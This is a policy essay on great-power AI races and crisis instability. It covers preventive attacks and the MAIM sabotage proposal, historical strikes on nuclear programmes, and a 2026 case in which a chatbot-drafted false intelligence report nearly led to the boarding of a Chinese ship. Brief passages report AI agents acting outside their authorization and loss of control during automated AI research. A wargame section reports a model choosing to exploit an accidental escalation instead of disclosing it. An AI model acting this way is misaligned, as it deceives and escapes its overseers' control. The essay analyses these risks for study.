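None of this is crisis instability in the strict sense, because the companies did not fear attack and could slow down for two weeks without risking anyone's survival. A government could also cut corners for years because it feared a rival's progress, without considering war. The danger would then come from the system it deployed, and better testing would reduce that danger even if the rivalry stayed just as bitter.

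The pressure becomes more like that of July 1914 when one side learns that the other is about to build AGI. Tan expects reliable monitoring of AI projects to calm a race while both states are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time to be careful. But the same monitoring would later show the state that was behind that its rival was close to AGI. It might then rush to deploy an unsafe system within days, as Russia's generals hurried to mobilize because they expected a German attack.

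Whether a government would deploy early depends on how bad it thinks coming second would be. If the first state with AGI probably can't disarm a nuclear power that has taken precautions, a nuclear power that comes second would be poorer and weaker, but it would survive and could try to catch up. Early deployment is then mainly a safety problem. Models of AI races assume that the government that is behind can only hurry or wait. But if it believes that coming second means subjection and has nothing ready to deploy, it could also try to stop its rival from finishing.

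## Attacking a rival's AI programme before it succeeds

A government that expects to lose the race could try to cripple its rival's AI programme with hackers, saboteurs or missiles. Such an attack would be preventive, and the closest parallel to its motive is German leaders' fear in 1914 of the army Russia would have by 1917.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophes that a race could cause. They think it especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate others once it has AGI. Germany faced the same commitment problem with Russia, but AI makes it worse. Russia's rearmament threatened Germany with bad odds in a later war, while a government that believes AGI will give its rival a decisive strategic advantage expects to have no chance of winning one.

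### When an attack would look worthwhile

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) use four variables to explain what would lead a government to attack a rival's AI programme before it succeeds. Clark (2025) quotes these variables in *Import AI 430* from a later version of the paper.

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is most likely to attack a rival's AI programme when its leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up, so it has less to lose by waiting.

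The government also has to think that an attack would work. Whether it would depends on how the rival is building AGI, since a programme that needs a few enormous data centres offers better targets than one that can use many smaller ones. The government then has to weigh the possible consequences of attacking, which range from lost trade to nuclear war.

The last variable is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems to the government. Burdette and Demelash use "conflict" to cover both war and the excessive demands that a stronger rival might make. Britain never considered attacking the American atomic bomb programme in 1945, although the bomb left the United States far stronger than Britain, because it did not expect conflict with the Americans.

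To take invented numbers, suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival with AGI would subjugate it, and that a general war would mean a loss of 300 units. The expected benefit of attacking is half the loss from subjugation, multiplied by the chance that the attack stops the rival for good. The net benefit is that amount minus the direct losses from the attack and the expected loss from a general war.

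| Means of attack | Chance of stopping the rival | Direct cost | Chance of general war | Net gain if subjugation costs 100 | Net gain if subjugation costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 10% | 1 | 0.5% | +2.5 | +12.5 |
| Open cyberattack | 20% | 3 | 3% | −2 | +18 |
| Missile strikes | 40% | 5 | 10% | −15 | +25 |

If the state rates the harm of subjugation at 100, only covert sabotage is worth trying. If it thinks subjugation would be as bad as a general war, all three options are better than waiting, and missile strikes are the best. The case for attacking also grows stronger as the state expects more hostility from its rival. If the harm is 100 and there is only a one in five chance that the rival would attempt subjugation, even covert sabotage brings a small net loss.

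The last two columns of the table have the same rival AI and the same attacker's weapons, and differ only in what the attacker believes losing would mean. This is why Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, puts more weight on leaders' beliefs about AI than on what AI can actually do.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems obviously right, but the leaders who believe it are the most likely to attack. The dilemma may be less severe than he suggests, because a leader who also came to believe that superintelligence could escape its owner's control would have a reason to want a joint halt, as Katzke and Futerman argue. But that leader would still fear a rival who was less worried about losing control.

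Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and they keep this conclusion in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

This is surprising, since the state without AGI has more to fear. A likely reason is that the state with AGI knows what it can do, and may be able to use it to make an attack more effective and weaken any retaliation. A state trying to stop its rival from building the first AGI has to risk war over a technology that nobody has yet seen working. A monopolist whose rival is catching up is also a declining state in Powell's sense, even though it is still stronger than its rival.

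From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its intelligence services thought the Soviet Union would probably not have one until about 1953, and some Americans urged an attack before then, but Truman never ordered one. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is only one case. The United States had few bombs in those years, and the Soviet army could have invaded western Europe in response. A state with AGI might not face such obstacles.

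### The proposal for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to turn the temptation to attack into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI, now runs Meta's AI work. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side would be destroyed in return if it attacked.

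The threat is directed at the AI project and only later, if at all, at the country behind it. A government would begin with espionage to find out how far its rival had got. It could then secretly sabotage training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the attacker see whether the milder steps were enough.

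Hendrycks and his co-authors want to tie the threat to particular activities, above all "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that runs without human researchers. Their example is thousands of AI systems designing their own successors.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the reasoning before criticizing it. The argument is that if superintelligence brings world domination, China would rather risk war than let the United States have it first. The United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China over it. Both governments would therefore accept a slower pace, and neither would get far enough ahead to frighten the other. The argument also applies with the roles reversed if China is in the lead.

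Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states could have a motive to stop the leading state's AI project even if they didn't fear being dominated. In an "intelligence recursion", where AI systems do the research that improves AI, people would supervise very little of the work, so the leading state might lose control of what it built. That risk would give even its allies a reason to want the project stopped.

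### Exposed data centres and exposed missiles

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens a state if it attacks, MAIM threatens a state for making progress in AI. The political scientist Michael Mazarr considers this a fundamental flaw. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War was stable because neither side could launch a successful first strike, while MAIM institutionalizes first strikes.

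Schelling's analysis suggests that this is only partly right. Cold War deterrence protected the weapons each side would use to retaliate and left the cities exposed. Under MAIM, the data centres are exposed much as the cities were. If China wrecked an American project, the United States would still have its hackers and missiles and could wreck China's project in return, so China would gain little by going first.

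This holds only as long as the data centres are not themselves weapons. Once their AI runs a country's cyber operations or missile defence, an attack on them also weakens the country's ability to retaliate. If whoever attacked first could destroy the rival's project and keep its own, each government would have to fear the other striking first, and MAIM would create the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

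Mazarr raises the related difficulty that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might be able to block all later attacks. Its rivals would know that they were going to lose the ability to sabotage it but not when, whereas Germany's planners in 1914 thought they knew when their own opportunity would end.

### How much an attacker could destroy

In an earlier essay criticizing MAIM, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Mueller argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

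Milder methods might not do enough. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good copy. He compares attacks on hardware to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips are spread among different operators and come in different designs, and an operator who noticed an attack could switch off the power.

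Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is very exposed at present. It relies on hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings so large and hot that they would be difficult to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could protect itself against all this, but the time and effort would slow it in the race.

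The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. The defenders of MAIM are right that an attacker can interrupt a training run that uses everything the developer has. If the run needs five large data centres working together and the developer has only five, disabling one is enough. If the developer has 20 and any five will do, the attacker has to disable 16. Mazarr is right that stopping a country from building AGI at all is harder, since the researchers would still know how to do it and the remaining data centres could take over the work.

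Delaying a rival can be useful, but how useful depends on what happens next. If an attacker is a year behind and delays its rival by a year, the two are level. But the rival now has a strong reason to attack the attacker's data centres, and the two are no closer to an agreement.

### No equivalent of a missile launch

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no event comparable to a nuclear attack, which nobody would mistake for normal commerce. A rival could approach superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which seems worth a war. Strategists call this tactic salami slicing.

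An intelligence recursion is meant to supply the missing line, but Abecassis doubts that it can. AI's help to researchers grows smoothly, so there may be no day on which AI-assisted research becomes automated research. A recursion might also go too fast for anyone to respond, and a government that waited for one would have almost no margin for error.

Drawing the line earlier creates other problems. A model trained to program well will probably be good at AI research too, so a ban on dangerous capabilities would also cover much ordinary development. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also improve a model a good deal after training by giving it better tools or further instruction, so a test during training may miss abilities it gains later.

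Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line, just as laws restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". The United States has never said how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

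Vagueness about the punishment is less of a problem than vagueness about the offence, however. Both governments know when one has shut down the other's power grid, but a government whose companies are automating their research a little more each month may not know that it has crossed a line. If Rendall and colleagues are right that the early stages of an intelligence explosion have arguably begun, companies may already be starting to cross the line that MAIM's proponents prefer.

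### What a government could know about a rival's AI

AI developers often misjudge their own progress, and a foreign intelligence service has to judge it from a distance. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence reports would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and his colleagues expected each side to watch the other with something close to paranoia, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

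Abecassis points out that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that it doesn't have to rely on spies. But to make a precise threat about hidden activity, the state needs the information that the inspections would provide. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else of value, such as ordinary data centres or power stations, but it would then be threatening serious damage to a country that might have nothing to hide.

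Hendrycks and Khoja think states could get better information. Intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' technology and would need no special orders to watch AI laboratories. Inspectors, perhaps with help from AI, could later check where chips are and what they are being used for. Their main argument, though, is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They write that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and nobody puts cooperative measures in place.

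That is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy. It also means that MAIM's defenders are more worried than most of its critics about the pressure to attack. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no government will face a moment when it must act or submit. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a moment is likely and want rules for it. The critics may be right that MAIM would work badly, but governments could still want to attack.

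### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that MAIM may fail even if the threat of attack is believable. A state that obeys has to halt its project, which it would also lose in an attack, so it might as well continue.

Suppose an attempt to build superintelligence costs 10 and success is worth 100. If sabotage means only the loss of the project, the attempt is worth making unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. Abecassis concludes that attackers would need to threaten punishment beyond the AI programme. If the attackers would also destroy other assets worth 40, the attempt stops being worthwhile once the chance of sabotage reaches about 64 per cent. The larger threat deters better, but carrying it out would look much more like an ordinary war.

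It is also doubtful that a government would carry out such an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and American leaders who guessed this might treat a Chinese threat as a bluff. Most people today regard training a model as legitimate business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

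They add that MAIM doesn't have to stop a determined state to be useful. Rising sabotage would show the state how alarmed its rivals were and steer it towards less risky methods of research. The state would also have to divert money from progress to protecting its data centres. If it protected them and refused all talks, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions.

The last step, treating protection as proof of hostility, is the weakest, because a state that feared sabotage would also bury its cables, guard its buildings and keep foreigners out, even if it had no wish to dominate anyone. That inference is a very clear example of the security dilemma. It could also discourage a frightened state from defending itself, as Stalin's fear of provoking Germany did in 1941. RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite policy of making the American AI industry so hard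 to damage that nobody thinks an attack worthwhile.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest historical evidence comes from states that feared a rival's atomic bomb. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention American plans against China's programme in the 1960s, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to what the United States has been doing to Iran. The best-known cases had different outcomes.

| Date | Attacker and target | What the attacker did | What followed |
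|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States, China | Considered an attack and decided against it | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Considered an attack during a border conflict | China kept its small arsenal and enlarged it |
| 1981 | Israel, Iraq | Bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| 1994 | United States, North Korea | Considered bombing the Yongbyon site, then negotiated | North Korea froze the site for some years and tested a bomb in 2006 |
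| 2007 | Israel, Syria | Bombed a reactor under construction | Syria did not rebuild it |
| About 2009–10 | United States and Israel (neither has admitted it), Iran | Damaged centrifuges with Stuxnet | Iran replaced them and continued |
| 2025 | Israel and United States, Iran | Bombed enrichment sites | The United States and Iran were at war the next year |

Governments have clearly taken this option seriously, against great powers as well as small ones. The American deliberations of 1963–64 closely match the AI case because the feared weapon did not yet exist. But the countries in this list that were attacked, Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both seriously considered attacking China and held back, even though China had only a handful of bombs in 1969. China and the United States are now both well-armed nuclear powers, so the two cases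 in the top rows are a better guide than Osirak.

The results of past strikes also give an attacker little reason for confidence. Only the Syrian case looks like a clear success, and there Israel destroyed a single reactor that had not yet started up. The attack on Osirak may have done more harm than good, because Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into his nuclear programme. AI is a harder target in most respects. A reactor has one purpose and stays in one place, while the data centres that train an advanced model may also serve hospitals and banks, which an attack would harm too.

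These are famous cases, so they can't show how often governments considered an attack and dropped the idea without leaving much trace. They probably also understate how often governments didn't consider attacking a rival's nuclear programme at all.

### Simulated races

Abecassis has taken part in two tabletop exercises in which human players simulated a race to superintelligence, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed AI development but never stopped it, even when players used physical strikes or unrestrained cyberwarfare. He describes a stable dynamic in which both sides continue at a slower pace.

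Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's models of two states approaching AGI, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. When Root adds dangers that both states share, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation to limit the technology's spread can become possible.

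Both results fit the table of invented numbers, in which covert sabotage was worthwhile long before missile strikes were. But they are weak evidence of how often real governments would act this way. Players in a game don't risk losing real cities, and people who sign up for an exercise about superintelligence already take the idea seriously, which many real officials don't.

Steady sabotage may also be less stable in reality than in an exercise. Rendall and colleagues warn that if an enemy secretly compromised a government's systems through cyberattacks, that government might enter a confrontation overestimating its own strength. The attacker couldn't correct the mistake without revealing its access, and secrecy caused the same problem in Korea in 1950.

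### Reasons to expect no attack

The most important reason is nuclear retaliation. If Fearon is right that AGI can't take away a prepared state's second strike, a Chinese government that loses the AI race can still protect its survival without bombing data centres in Virginia. Attacking them would put that survival at risk much sooner than American AI would. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether tiny AI-guided drones could disable a nuclear deterrent by blocking the missiles' launch mechanisms. He thinks this is unlikely to succeed completely, so dozens of warheads might still be ready to fire.

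None of this would restrain a government that had stopped trusting its own deterrent.

Many leaders also don't expect superintelligence, or don't expect it to be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a leader would have to be very confident in the theory before risking war. Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and China's freely available models will win it influence around the world. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

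This disbelief could disappear quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones. Delaney gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will come to expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, because he thinks China's understanding of AI will grow greatly in the coming years. That is one informed person's guess, and China would still have to decide that attacking was better than the alternatives.

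Instead of attacking, a rival can follow closely behind the leader, copying methods that have been shown to work without paying for the failures. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, while capabilities advanced at a pace both countries could absorb. Under those conditions, China has little to fear from being second, and the shift in power is neither large nor lasting in Burdette and Demelash's framework.

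A reply defending MAIM, posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, explains that if progress speeds up, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in capability. If research went ten times as fast, a follower six months behind would be missing the equivalent of five years of progress at the old rate. A strategy of following could therefore look sensible to a government until it failed.

Theft is another alternative to attack. A trained model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal one today if it wanted to. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project had obtained much of the American bomb's design by 1945, at almost no risk of war. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived.

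In the reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, theft counts as a mild form of maiming because it also narrows the gap between states. This is partly right, but theft leaves the victim's project running and kills nobody, so it is much less likely than an attack to lead to escalation. Theft is also of limited use, because a stolen model needs a great many advanced chips to run and would soon be out of date during an intelligence explosion, so the thief would have to keep breaking in to steal newer models.

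Theft therefore makes an attack less likely only while it remains possible. If American laboratories became secure enough to keep Chinese spies out, Beijing would lose its cheapest way of keeping up and its best source of reassurance about what the Americans were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger is clearest in the case of Russia, whose AI industry is weak. They suggest that such a state might prefer preventive war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' work or steal their best models. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that far behind posed relatively little danger because it had no AI to deploy, but Russia could still attack with missiles.

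### Taiwan

American AI depends on chips made in Taiwan, which China claims and has long threatened to take by force. An attack on the island would therefore be part of an old dispute, unlike an attack on data centres in the United States, which would be a new kind of act in a dispute about a new technology. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend Taiwan.

Blockading or seizing Taiwan would therefore serve two of Beijing's aims, setting back American AI and gaining control of the island. In the earlier table, missile strikes had an expected benefit of 20 and a cost of 35, so they were not worthwhile when the loss from subjugation was 100. Suppose seizing Taiwan has the same cost and the same benefit against American AI, and that China values control of the island at another 20. Neither benefit alone would justify the attack, but together they come to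 40, which exceeds the cost. Fear of American AI could therefore start a war over Taiwan without being its main cause.

American export controls, which have aimed since 2022 to keep the best chips out of China, make the combination worse. The better they work, the less China would lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped production, and the larger the American share of the damage would be.

But cutting off the supply of chips works slowly. The chips already installed in American data centres would keep running, and a project a few months from AGI could probably finish. To prevent American AGI this way, China would have to act a year or more ahead, relying on a forecast when the evidence of danger was weakest. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona. As production there grows, a blockade of Taiwan will do less harm to American AI, so a Chinese government considering one for this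 purpose would have reason to act early. For both reasons, the danger is of a preventive blockade, begun well before AGI is close. In a crisis in the last weeks before AGI, China would be more likely to sabotage the data centres themselves.

Washington would struggle to tell why China had acted. A blockade meant only to force Taiwan into political talks would still threaten the chip supply, and American officials who thought AI would determine which country was most powerful this century might treat it as an attack on their own programme. They would then see much more at stake than the island, and so would China if it reasoned the same way. In July 1914, the powers similarly came to see more at stake than Serbia.

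## Machine speed, delegated decisions and false alarms in a crisis

If China blockaded Taiwan, American officers would have to judge quickly what China planned to do next, and they would use AI to help. Armed forces already rely on AI to sort surveillance data, identify possible targets and suggest responses. These tools could make a crisis more dangerous even if neither government had AGI or had planned an attack. Military AI would play the part that Taylor gave the railway timetables only if it shortened the time for diplomacy and made early steps hard to reverse.

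### From sensor to action

Suppose a satellite photographs a rival's missile launchers leaving their base. Several things have to happen before anyone acts on the picture.

| Step | What AI changes | How an error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors collect data | Drones and satellites can watch more places at once | Decoys or old maps enter the system as facts |
| Software analyses the data | Hours of work take minutes | The software misidentifies an object or invents a detail |
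| Software recommends a response | Options appear at once | The reader sees a clear answer without the doubts behind it |
| A person approves | Little, unless the person checks less | The officer assumes that somebody else has checked |
| Forces act | Units get their orders sooner | A correction arrives after the missile has left |

AI saves the most time in analysis and in drafting recommendations. Approval stays slow because a careful officer may want to call another agency, ask for a second photograph or wake a superior. A commander who wants to go even faster has to shorten the approval step, which is when people are most likely to notice a mistake.

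Faster analysis can also give leaders longer to think. Suppose a rival's launchers can fire six hours after leaving their base, and analysts need three hours to work out what they are seeing. Leaders then have three hours to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to ten minutes, they have five hours and fifty minutes. But if the rival also uses AI to plan its attack, and its launchers can fire after one hour, leaders have only 50 minutes, compared with three hours when neither side used AI. The effect on diplomacy depends on whether AI speeds up attacks more than it speeds up warnings. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, warns that AI may compress response times and make failures harder to address.

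Human approval can also become a formality. An officer who receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The battery needed a human decision to fire, but the crew had about a minute to make it. They fired, killing both airmen.

Delegation goes further by letting a machine take or trigger a decision without new human approval. Navies have done this for decades with the guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, because no crew could react in time. The case for delegation is good when the target is a missile a few seconds away, but it weakens as the target becomes more ambiguous and the consequences spread beyond the ship.

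Whether an early step can be undone depends more on the weapon than on the AI. A commander can call back aircraft and boarding parties, but not a ballistic missile. Armies want drones that can finish a mission without a radio link to their operators, because an enemy can jam it. But while the link is jammed, a government that changes its mind can't call those drones back.

### Why false alarms are easier to believe in a crisis

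Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In quiet times, the chance of an attack on any day might be one in 10,000. Over a million such days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 9 per cent of its alarms would be real, so a sensible officer would doubt each one.

In a crisis, the same officer might put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in 100. If that estimate were right, a million such days would bring 9,900 real alarms and 990 false ones, so 91 per cent of alarms would be real. The system is no more accurate than before, but its alarms now look convincing. If the officer has overestimated the chance of an attack, the alarms will look far more convincing than they should.

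An independent second source helps a great deal. In quiet times, a second sensor that also catches 99 per cent of attacks, and gives a false alarm only one time in 100, would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 9 to 91 per cent when both sensors give one. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction, partly because ground radar had detected nothing and partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. But if the second source only repeats the output of the first, the chance stays at 9 per cent. AI makes it easier to mistake repetition for confirmation, since one wrong identification can appear in a summary, a map and a briefing that all look like separate evidence.

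With the losses used earlier for Schelling's model, a government that has a secure second strike and is 91 per cent sure of an attack would expect to lose 64 by waiting and 59 by striking, a difference of only 5. If its forces were exposed and it would lose 160 if struck unprepared, it would expect to lose 146 by waiting and 56 by striking. A false alarm is therefore much more dangerous to a country that thinks its deterrent is vulnerable.

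### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on 18 September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

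An analyst at Special Operations Command had written it with a chatbot's help. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. The command's Pacific branch in Hawaii supplied information about the ship's cargo manifest, which the analyst entered into the chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated the result. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was carrying.

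The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's story at length and shows how many sources made each claim. Four sources described the plan to intercept, and two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and one other source said military aircraft were already in the air. The best-known phrase, that the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war", comes from a single source.

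Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI, and discovered the mistake. They called the operation off. (The Jerusalem Post's version credits the analyst with the discovery, but CNN's own text credits officials.)

The military has not given its side. The Pentagon and its Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. According to the news agency IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate and wanted safeguards to keep AI errors out of any intelligence that might prompt an attack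 on a nuclear-armed adversary. Wilkinson's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026) reports that in October two Democratic representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump that the incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China". None of these letters adds evidence about what happened.

### What the incident is evidence of

Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that all this happened under direct human supervision. That is right, and it undercuts the idea that keeping people involved is enough. The analyst trusted the chatbot, and the officers who prepared the operation trusted the analyst's report. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because military readers tend to trust reports in the standard format, and this one had the usual signs that somebody had checked its contents.

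People also stopped the operation, but only when aircraft were already in the air. This one case is little evidence of how often people catch such errors, because an error that nobody discovered would look like ordinary intelligence and CNN would not have reported it.

In the same war, a mistake that nobody caught in time led the American military to strike an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing 123 children. According to public reports that the senators cite, an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. How much AI was to blame is less clear here, since the same data could have misled human planners just as badly.

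The ship incident is weaker evidence about machine speed. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so the officers probably had hours to ask where the report came from, and no algorithm set their deadline. AI did save the analyst the time a proper check of the cargo would have taken, and the officers didn't spend that time on checking until the last moment.

It is also doubtful that boarding the ship would have led to war. In 1993 American intelligence concluded, without any help from AI, that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, and the inspectors found no such chemicals. China was furious, but the dispute went no further. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been riskier, because Chinese sailors might have died. Even so,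 for war with China to follow, Beijing would have had to decide that a ship was worth fighting the United States over.

The race with China helps explain why the checks were thin. Officials told CNN that the United States can't afford to fall behind in military AI in case it has to fight China. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the plan is to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models, while different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports from a government audit that the Pentagon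 office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

In race models, competitors deploy AI hastily to keep up with a rival. In a crisis, a system deployed this way can raise a false alarm about that same rival. FAS recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with such systems, all of which take time. AI agents have also acted outside their authorization, and a rival could mistake such an action for an attack by a state.

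### Language models in simulated crises

No government has let a language model run a crisis, so researchers have tested models in simulated ones. The early work is now mostly of historical interest because the models are so old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had each of five models in turn play all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, often in sudden jumps, and a few runs included nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual safety training.

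*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and 214 national security experts, working in teams, responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the imaginary members showed what the study calls "farcical harmony". Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the result. That is a serious failing in a stand-in for a real cabinet, where individual views can matter a great deal, as they did in July 1914 when Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg wanted different things.

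The most detailed experiment is in *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (Payne, 2026). Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the roles of the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced their intentions and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They moved simultaneously, so neither could wait and react.

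In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76 per cent reached the level of threats against cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a feature that Payne built in to imitate technical failures and unauthorized acts. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, even one as mild as an announcement, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with something more extreme. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen an action short of all-out war, and the program escalated it.

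Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. That rate isn't surprising, because if both sides take nuclear-level actions for ten turns, with a 10 per cent risk per action, the chance of at least one accident is 88 per cent. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and it could have said so publicly, but the models sometimes tried to exploit the accident instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and that this could be useful.

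Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it lost all four matches against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games. With a limit of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight matches and used them in every game. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another, and that safety tests should vary the time pressure. This is the most relevant result for crisis instability, because the July Crisis was full of ultimatums with time limits.

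The rules of the game explain some of the models' behavior, however. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decides the winner. Even millions of deaths don't lower a player's score. In the games with a deadline, play stops on the last turn, so a nuclear strike on that turn brings no retaliation. A losing player that cares only about winning should therefore escalate just before the end. The scoring also makes it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight available concessions, though Payne finds this alarming. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

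One scenario starts from the situation that Schelling feared. Both players are told that the enemy may launch within hours, that whoever strikes first "will likely survive and dominate" and that whoever hesitates faces annihilation. A model that attacks after this briefing has followed its logic, so the attack is little evidence of whether real leaders would come to believe such a briefing.

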